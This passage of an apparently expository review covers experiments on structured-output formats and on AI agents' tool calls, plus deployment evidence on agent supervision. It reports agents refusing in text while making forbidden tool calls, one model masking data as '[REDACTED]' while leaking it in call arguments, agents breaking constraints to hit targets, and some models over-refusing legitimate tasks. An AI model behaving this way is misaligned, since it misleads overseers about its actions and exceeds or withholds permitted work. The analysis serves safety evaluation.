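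Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and some writing tasks. For JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, they compared free answers with answers where the prompt only asked for the format and answers where a mask also enforced it. They accepted correct answers with broken formatting, so a missing bracket did not count as a reasoning error.

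The six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks, four formats and two decoding conditions make 144 combinations. Accuracy was significantly lower than in free form in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4, about as many as chance alone would produce. The losses were concentrated in mathematics, where 40 of 48 combinations got worse. In science, only 7 of 48 showed any significant change.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. The mask lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without a mask. Masking did raise the share of validly formatted outputs, from 55.7% to 92.2%.

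Shortened reasoning may be part of the explanation. In 71% of the paired comparisons, the structured output was shorter than the free one, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. Models turned a right answer into a wrong one least often when the two outputs were similar in length, and more than 40% of the time when the lengths differed most. This is only a correlation, and outputs that became much longer also did badly.

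Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but no mask enforced it. The average change was +1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and +2.5 for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Masking was still a problem for GPT-5.4 nano outside JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points under an XML mask because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, so the drop seems to be specific to GPT-5.4 nano.

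When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX, an LLM judge's scores for writing quality also fell, by roughly 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging did not restore them. An office that has its model write letters directly in a typesetting format could therefore get worse letters, even if it removes the markup afterwards.

### Heavy schemas and forced calls

Fan found much larger losses for some models on 100 hard competition problems. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with four output methods.

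| Method | Accuracy | Median tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields | 51% | 436 |
| Prompt with a long, detailed schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With so few problems, the 9-point loss in JSON mode could be due to chance, but the other two losses are far too large for that. When forced to make a function call, the models filled in its arguments without writing any reasoning first. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

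The long schema gave the model room to reason, with fields for the known values, the approach, and each step with a check, and the model wrote more tokens than in free form. To test whether the length of these instructions caused the loss in accuracy, Fan wrote a prompt that requested the same information in ordinary prose. Over three runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.3% with a short free-form prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the schema. More than two thirds of the loss therefore came from the format itself.

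Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments but fell from 88.7% to 52.5% under Fan's long schema, mostly because a limit on output length cut off 49% of its replies. With four times as many tokens, it scored 84.0%. Lee and colleagues' mathematics schema was also lighter, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. With a similarly light schema in Fan's experiment, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form result. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the higher limit, so its loss had a different cause.

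Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, and that models with capacity to spare can do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, about 89% in every format, support this. But this evidence is shaky, because Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema in one batch and only 60% and 63% in later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to updates by the provider, an explanation that nobody outside the company can check. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on a harder mathematics test fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant.

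### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that constrained decoding does no harm and often helps. Their proof follows from the rescaling. Let *Y\** be the correct answer, consisting of *T* tokens. Masking changes its probability to

P<sub>C</sub>(*Y\**) = P(*Y\**)/(Z<sub>1</sub> × Z<sub>2</sub> × … × Z<sub>T</sub>),

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to *Y\**. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. If "Billing" is the right department, masking raised its probability from 0.54 to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

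The result also holds in the street-repairs example. If "Billing" is right, masking leaves its probability at 50%, while comparing complete names would have raised it to 91%. The result holds for greedy decoding too, because a mask doesn't change which token is chosen if the most likely token is allowed.

The proof requires the prompt, the reasoning written before the answer, and the expected format to be the same with and without the mask. The mask must allow the correct answer, and at every step at least one allowed token must have nonzero probability.

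The condition about the expected format is easy to break. Suppose the model answers the clerk's question with "5 March" 60% of the time, "March 5" 10% and "March 3" 30%. The clerk would accept either of the first two, so the model is right 70% of the time. If the schema requires the month first, the model has to start with "March" and then writes "3" 75% of the time, so its accuracy falls to 25%. The proof is still correct, because its comparison is between this 25% and the 10% of unmasked answers that were both right and in the required form.

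Nguyen and colleagues score their experiments in the same strict way, which explains some very large gains. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside JSON, its score on school mathematics rose from 0% without a mask to 86.7% with one. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had the exact format, and the researchers counted even JSON inside code-formatting marks as a failure. The mask made the answers usable, but the 0% score doesn't measure the model's mathematical ability. Lee and colleagues, who extracted answers from badly formatted replies, would have given the model credit for many of its unmasked replies. The strict score is more relevant if the office's software rejects badly formatted replies, while the lenient score is a better measure of reasoning.

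Some of the gains did come from correcting the content of answers. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then wrote "oya". With a mask that allowed only four-letter answers, it wrote "oyaa". Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 53.6% when the mask enforced only JSON and 71.0% when it also required four letters. Developers can add this kind of constraint only if they know something about the answer in advance, such as its length.

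A badly chosen list of labels can lower accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues told models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but let them answer only with substitutes such as "Good" and "Critical", Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. The complaints office should therefore use the same department names in its prompt and its schema.

### Reasoning before the constraint applies

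The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover a model that has to reason inside the schema. In that case, the format can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could raise or lower accuracy. Their experiments with the four names show how large the effect can be. Both columns below use masks that enforce JSON and a four-letter answer, but in the right-hand column the masks apply only after the model has finished reasoning in ordinary text.

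| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Separating reasoning from formatting also helped in the other experiments. Fan told models to solve each problem in ordinary text and then convert the solution to JSON, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its free-form score of 59.6%. Lee and colleagues used a second call to reformat a free answer, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-call method and lowered it in 2. Some of that gain may have little to do with format, since the two-call answers were often more accurate than ordinary free answers too.

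The results are therefore compatible. A mask on the final answer does little harm to accuracy and can improve it, if the mask allows the right answer in the form the model would use. Accuracy falls mainly when a model has to reason inside a demanding format or has no room to reason. Models differ in how much accuracy they lose, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

An instruction to put the conclusion first can cause a similar problem even without a schema. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that told it to reason in steps, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 20 runs. When that prompt was placed inside a product's much longer prompt, which also told the model to lead with specifics, it answered correctly in none of the runs with one version and 6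 of 20 with another. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. This is weak evidence, because the test used a single question and the prompts differed in many ways, but that reply shows the model committing to an answer that its later reasoning contradicted.

The office can give the model room to reason without enlarging the permitted set, as the reason field that the clerks requested for the 15-output form would. The model reasons in text that the software discards, and the mask applies only to the decision and the urgency level, so the case database still receives one of 15 outputs. Using a second call for this roughly doubles the number of tokens, while the single-call version that Nguyen and colleagues tested added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. If the clerks want to read the reasons, the developer should at least put the reason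 field before the decision, because a model cannot use reasoning that it has not yet written.

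## Experiments on actions: refusing in text and acting through tools

When a model acts through tools, money may have moved before anyone reads what it wrote alongside the call.

A refund call contains little more than an account number and an amount, but other calls have free-text arguments, such as the body of a message to the resident, and can contain as much unchecked writing as a letter. A refund call also changes the city's accounts, and empowerment is meant to measure this kind of influence outside the text. The model then bases its next call on the result. If the agent looks up the wrong account in its first step, it may refund the wrong resident in the second and send her a confirmation in the third.

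An agent can also write and act in the same turn, so its permitted outputs include declining in text to issue a refund while making a tool call that issues it. No form or letter allows this combination. Several experiments have measured how often models do something like this. Most use requests that a model ought to refuse, because a fixed rule can then determine whether a call was wrong.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

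Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) gave six models simulated jobs as assistants in pharmaceutical research, finance, education, human resources, law and infrastructure. (Mahajan and colleagues' study of value pairs is a separate paper with almost the same title.) Each job came with four or five simulated tools and records containing invented personal data. In seven scenarios per job the user asked for something the assistant should not do, and in two the request was legitimate. Of the three system prompts, one was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. Each request had two wordings, and tool calls were monitored in three ways. Each combination was run three times, which gave 17,420 usable runs.

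A program, not an LLM judge, decided whether a call was forbidden. In four of the jobs, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data was forbidden. In the other two, the verdict also depended on the call's arguments, so a request for patient records was forbidden but a request for a summary of side effects was not. The same calls always get the same verdict under these rules, however the model describes its actions. The rules can still misclassify calls. On legitimate requests, they flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, though some of those flags look reasonable. In one case, the user wanted to check a single setting, and DeepSeek retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration.

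The program searched each model's final text reply for refusal phrases and counted it as safe only if it contained one and included none of the invented personal data. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call, and how often it made one but still gave a safe final reply, as percentages of the runs with improper requests.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-use prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-use prompt |
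| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

The right-hand columns can make a model look better than it is, since one that never refuses cannot contradict itself. A more informative measure is the share of runs with a refusal that also contained a forbidden call. With the tool-use prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. Claude's share was 7.2%. With the safety prompt, the shares ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. An office that monitored its agent by looking for refusals in the text would therefore be misled much more often by some models than by others.

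Another failure was more common than contradiction. With the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 made a forbidden call and then repeated personal data in its reply in 57% of runs, while it made the call but refused in text in 7%.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's last message, which it wrote after its tool calls had finished. A model could therefore have looked up a record, seen what it contained and declined to pass it on. They count this as a violation because the query has already gone through. For the complaints office, the seriousness depends on the tool. An agent that reads a resident's file and then refuses to disclose it has kept the data within the office, but a refund issued before the refusal has already been paid.

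In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details in its reply with "[REDACTED]" but included the real values, such as social security numbers and passwords, in the arguments of its tool calls. Anyone who read only the reply would have thought the model had protected the data.

#### Is avoiding tools a safe response?

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's scoring advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the share with no forbidden calls was between 11% and 24% for all six models.

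That reading seems too harsh. When a request is improper and most of the available data is off limits, making no call is often right, and looking only at runs with a call leaves out the cases in which a model held back. A better test of judgement is whether the model still uses its tools when a request is legitimate. For DeepSeek, the prompt that encouraged tool use raised the safe share from 21% to 50%, mostly because the model made no tool call in 35% of runs instead of 7%. Nothing suggests that it became much better at telling forbidden calls from permitted ones.

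In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without these controls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs with both a forbidden call and personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

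### The same request with and without tools

Because the text and the tool calls came from the same runs, that experiment cannot show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. (A later paper mistakenly describes it as posing each request twice.) In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared responses in chat and with tools for five open-weight models. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a chat request without tools, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools in which the user applied more pressure. Half of the groups were harmful (384 per model) and half were benign. The prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law.

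Their 20 rules, one for each tool, mostly check arguments. A rule might flag a call that asks for protected data, sends it to an unapproved recipient, or leaves a required approval field empty. Checking arguments is closer to what the complaints office would need, since its agent must be able to issue refunds, but only with the right approval. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model.

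The main measure is conditioned divergence. If R is the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, then

conditioned divergence = (number of requests in R that led to an unsafe call with tools) / |R|.

Restricting the count to R keeps a model's overall tendency to refuse from directly affecting the result. With ordinary tool prompts, divergence ranged from about 10% to 52%. The last column of the table, derived from the paper's other figures, gives the rate of unsafe calls for requests the model had not refused in chat.

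| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls when the chat version got no refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusal in chat gives some information about what it will do with tools. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe tool call when it had refused the chat version of the request as when it had not. For Qwen the difference was small, so a refusal in chat would be little help in predicting whether it would act on the request.

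Command-R's low divergence is limited evidence of safety. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low tool use was not specific to harmful requests.

System prompts changed the results substantially. With explicit safety instructions, Gemma's divergence was 3%, down from 25% with a neutral prompt, but Qwen's was still 39%. User pressure raised divergence for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models, so pressure alone cannot explain the gap.

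#### Tools and wording changed together

Gupta and colleagues' design cannot establish their claim that the failure is intrinsic to the tool-call setting. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the prompts in the tool conditions named specific ones and told the model to use them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that either the tools or the new wording could have changed the model's behaviour. The experiments on opinions found that rewording a question can reverse an answer even when the format stays the same. Comparing responses to two differently worded chat requests would show how much disagreement to expect without any tools.

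*Mind the GAP* offers some indirect evidence on this point. The user named the tools in half of its runs and described only the goal in the other half. With the neutral prompt, the wording made a significant difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, whose share of runs with a forbidden call was about 10 percentage points higher when the user named the tools. This suggests that naming a tool is not the whole explanation, though both versions were requests to an agent with tools rather than ordinary chat.

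### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. While a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, and they call a new prompt's position along it refusal activation. In four of the five models, refusal activation was weaker on average when the prompt came with tools. Llama showed no clear change.

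A weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen prompt that did not, so chance is 0.5.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it during tool use to its value for the matching chat request. If the signal were the only cause, all the unsafe calls should have disappeared. 13% disappeared for Llama, 20% for Mistral, 24% for Qwen, 34% for Command-R and 90% for Gemma. The Command-R and Gemma figures are each based on fewer than 40 unsafe calls. Llama's figure is also hard to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls was 61% in this test but 29% in the main experiment.

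In most cases where a call disappeared, the model made no call at all. When a model still made one, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts more than what it asks a tool to do. Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback, since in Mistral and Llama the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones.

The name "refusal signal" fits some models poorly. Removing the direction made Command-R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. A developer with access to a model's internal states could use the signal as a warning that a tool call needs checking, but it would be a poor replacement for the check itself.

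### Does learning to refuse in text carry over?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models write text and choose tools through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the process for writing text. If so, training a model to refuse in text should have little effect on its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

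The agent had a single tool, which fetched a web page from an address in the request. Each of 296 harmful tasks had a matching benign request to summarize the same page. The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the benign requests and on 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so the request affected whether they called it. The requested action mattered more than the topic. On a subset of 147 tasks, replacing the action with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the topic changed it by 8.

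For 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This share ranged from zero to 47% across models. The objection about timing does not apply to these cases, because the models had not yet seen the page and could not have been reacting to its contents.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful tasks appeared in the test. In three models, the training reduced harmful calls while preserving at least 94.9% of benign ones.

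| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call before training | Reduction after training, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 19.6 |
| Hermes-3 | 85% | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 61.5 |

Refusals can therefore carry over from text to tools, so the two processes cannot be entirely separate. But the transfer was incomplete even in these models, and the other four gave no clear result. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also stopped calling the tool on benign requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B made almost a fifth fewer calls on benign requests. Each model was trained only once, so another run could have given different results. The tool could only read a page, and nobody has shown that the same training would stop an agent from sending a payment.

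#### Harm without a call

A model can also withhold the call and cause harm in its text. Nawal and colleagues therefore scored both cases:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Mistral-7B responded harmfully to about 67% of harmful requests, although it looks like the safest of the seven models if only tool calls are counted. It called the tool on 7.8% of the requests and gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining cases, so its overall rate was 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67. If the office tested only its agent's tool calls, it could miss a letter that reveals how to cheat the refund system.

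### Whether refusing is one of the options

An agent's design can make refusal easier or harder. If the software around a model requires a tool call at every step and offers no tool for stopping, the model has no permitted way to refuse. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks when they had neither a separate step for reasoning about safety nor an explicit refusal action. With both, they refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of benign ones, respectively.

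The figure of zero may reflect the setup as much as the models, since an agent without a refusal action has no standard way to register a refusal. GPT-4o's harm score, which avoids that problem, fell from 0.31 to 0.07. The comparison changed the reasoning and the available actions together, so it does not show which of them helped. For the complaints office, adding a tool that refers a case to a clerk would be easy, and it would give the agent an alternative to refusing in words while looking for the next tool call.

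### Stated values and chosen actions

Work on values uses the word "action" more loosely. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, first asked seven models how far they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 scenarios that each combined a country with a topic. In a separate task, the models chose between two written descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it. A language model had generated the 14,784 descriptions.

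The choice conflicted with the stated value in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. The paper calls the gap substantial and emphasizes another measure, F1, whose country averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.67. These scores look worse than the raw percentages partly because F1 here focuses on the values a model rejects, and models accepted 70% to 80% of all values. Random answers would score about 0.3. Which model is most consistent also depends on the measure, since GPT-4o had the fewest conflicts but GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1.

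Neither task involved a tool or had any consequence. The study measured the "action" as a forced choice between two texts and the stated value as an average of ratings on a scale, so it compares two constrained formats. Some of the descriptions also concern situations that no model faces, such as choosing a family's doctor. The result adds to the evidence that one kind of answer does not reliably predict another, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would act on a value it had endorsed.

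*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real behaviour. It gave agents multi-step tasks with a performance target that they could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Some versions explicitly required the result, while others only rewarded it. Models often broke the constraint and later judged their own runs to be unethical. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a rate of up to 93.5% for this. The contrast is not only between text and action, however, because the later question drew attention to ethics while the original task drew attention to the target. Still, the result suggests that an office cannot rule out such behaviour by asking a model whether it approves of it.

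### What a single call leaves out

Most of these tests end after one request and a few calls, but the complaints agent may take 30 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing a forbidden call, the chance of at least one in 30 steps would be 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%.

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including some frontier models, on longer tasks. A second language model played the user and adapted to the agent's replies, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The tools acted on a simulated environment that recorded every change. Checks of the executed actions overrode the agent's own account of them, and judges or people decided cases the records left unclear. For conversations with an improper aim, the table gives the share in which the agent completed a prohibited action.

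| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Full length, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 44% |

The failure rate rose with conversation length in all 13 models. A one-turn test would have caught none of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and less than a third of Mistral Large 3's. Part of the rise is unavoidable, since a longer conversation gives the agent more chances to fail, but the rise was slower than the simple formula predicts. With an independent 18% risk at every turn, Mistral Large 3 would have failed in 80% of conversations by the eighth turn, but it failed in 47%. Some scenarios probably cause a model to fail early, while others never do.

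Rates were 1 to 14 percentage points higher with working tools than in the text-only version for every model. A model with a low rate could also fail to complete legitimate tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 74% of the legitimate tasks that closely resembled the improper ones, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. They report that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent refused and later completed the prohibited action in 4% of conversations, but that it completed one at all in only 2%. They also report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of legitimate tasks and wrongly refused 10%, although each task can have only one outcome. Their finding that it took until turn 11 for half of the failures to occur is based on only 16 conversations. The direction of the effect is plausible and consistent across models, but its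 size needs an independent test.

Long tasks also create violations that no single call contains. The complaints agent might have permission to read a resident's address and to send messages. If it sends one resident's address to another, each call passes a rule that checks calls one at a time. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this limit in their rules, and cite other work in which sequences of harmless-looking calls achieved a harmful result more than 90% of the time. Permissions can also change during a task. In one *BLINDSPOT* scenario, an approval that was valid earlier in the conversation has lapsed by the time the agent shares a file, so a check has to test whether the approval is still valid when the agent makes the call.

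These experiments mostly test requests with an improper aim. Most residents who write to the office just want their money back, and the agent is more likely to fail by misreading a payment in its second step and relying on that error in the next ten. A test of refusals would not detect this, however many steps it had. The office would have to run ordinary complaints from start to finish and check the final accounts against what they should contain.

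## Deployed systems: usage records, surveys, a trial and incidents

The organizations that build and run deployed systems decide which tools an agent has and how long it can run, as researchers did in the experiments on tool calls. The available evidence suggests that most of these organizations give their agents fairly little freedom, but this evidence comes mainly from people who build or sell agents.

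### Steps before a person intervenes

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed agent developers and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in regular use or in a pilot. Sixty of those 86 respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. 68% of the 60 reported at most 10 steps, including 47% who reported fewer than five.

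In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan. That agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, where automated tests checked its changes.

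Some teams limited what their agents could affect. One agent that investigates software faults can write a bug report for an engineer but cannot change the running system, and another has only the access rights of the employee using it. Leaving the refund tool off the complaints agent's list is the same kind of limit. Other teams relied partly on instructions, which the model may not follow. Agents that serve outside customers typically had the longest prompts, because developers had added many rules about what the agent should avoid.

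A limit on steps is weaker than a limit on tools. If the complaints agent had to stop for a clerk after every ten steps, it could still refund the wrong resident on the second step. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a forbidden call, the chance of at least one before the first pause would be about 10%. The pause does limit how many later steps can build on an error.

People also do most of the evaluation. Of the 31 developers who described their methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules (developers could name more than one). Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known correct results). For some systems, slow feedback makes a benchmark hard to build. The team behind the insurance agent learns of certain errors only when an approval is delayed or someone loses money.

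These percentages are rough. Pan and colleagues recruited the 31 developers through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and their own professional networks, not by random sampling. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share relying on human checks could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%. Pan and colleagues also set out to learn from successful deployments, so they would tend to miss an organization that gave an agent too much freedom and then withdrew it. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

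### A million tool calls

Usage logs show how agents are used without relying on developers' descriptions of their own systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made with Claude, and used Claude to label each call from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

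The figure for human involvement is probably too high. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff could review an action later in software that Anthropic cannot see.

Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how far the agent was working without explicit human instructions, and for risk, meaning how much harm an error could do. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls.

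| Group of calls | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Put bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |

An agent that sends reminders on its own can do little damage, while one that fetches a medical record on request can expose private data. These examples fit the distinction between an agent's freedom and the effects of its actions, but they come from the extremes of the ratings, and a model assigned the scores. The risk score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading seems low. The company could not tell whether the trades were real, and many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.

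Supervision was thinner on harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

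Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks that need more correction. Watching also works better for software than for payments, because a programmer can test a change and undo it before release, but a clerk can't stop a refund that the complaints agent has already sent.

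The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. A description of typical use would therefore miss the longest turns, when the agent has the most time to make mistakes.

The company sells agents, so it has an interest in how readers interpret these results. The study ends by arguing against rules that would require a person to approve every action. That argument may be right, and the study acknowledges most of the weaknesses described here. But outsiders cannot examine the logs, and privacy rules stop the company's own researchers from reading the customer data behind the labels. The sample also covers only one provider, and nearly half of the calls are in software engineering.

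The percentages from the survey and the logs are also not comparable, because the survey counts agents and the logs count calls. Suppose ten agents each make one call a day with a clerk's approval, and an eleventh makes 90 calls a day without it. Then 91% of agents are supervised, but only 10% of calls are. Sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that work in long sequences, while a survey gives a pilot with a few users the same weight as a system with a million. The logs also treat each call separately, so they cannot reveal harm from a sequence of calls that each look harmless.

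### One chatbot with and without generated text

Unlike those two sources, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens to users at different levels of openness. It reports a randomized trial of Woebot, an app that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in short conversations. For two weeks in autumn 2023, 79 adults used a version with scripted replies and 81 used a version in which language models wrote some of the replies.

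The generative version restricted what both participants and models could say. Software screened every message a participant typed, kept those that suggested self-harm or violence away from the models, and steered users who wandered off topic back to the exercise. The prompt forbade diagnoses and medical advice, and each reply was checked for format and banned words before it reached the screen. The models wrote 2,207 replies, about 27 per participant. Participants averaged 267 exchanges, so scripts probably still supplied most of the conversation.

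The trial recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the app. Afterwards, two members of the study team read each generated reply and found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They marked four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a participant who had written in Spanish. The paper's discussion calls these a "guardrail break", although its results count them as passes. The fourth, to someone with a hangover, said that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". It also passed, because it broke none of the team's rules.

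When the app summarized a participant's problem and asked whether it had understood correctly, participants said yes 98% of the time in the generative version and 69% in the scripted one. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If the generative version seriously harmed one user in 100, a group of 81 people would still have a 44% chance of including no cases. At 95% confidence, zero cases are compatible with a rate of up to about 3.6%, which could mean about 3,600 people harmed in a service with 100,000 users.

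Finding no failures in 2,207 replies would put the failure rate below about one in 740 if the replies were independent. Replies to the same person in the same exercise are not independent, so the rate could be higher. The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan to do so. That was sensible for a first trial, but it removed the people a bad reply could harm most. Woebot Health funded the study, all 15 authors worked there at the time, and the data are confidential. The results support the limited claim that a company can add some heavily filtered generated text to a scripted app without causing frequent serious harm over two weeks.

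### Tessa, before and after generated replies

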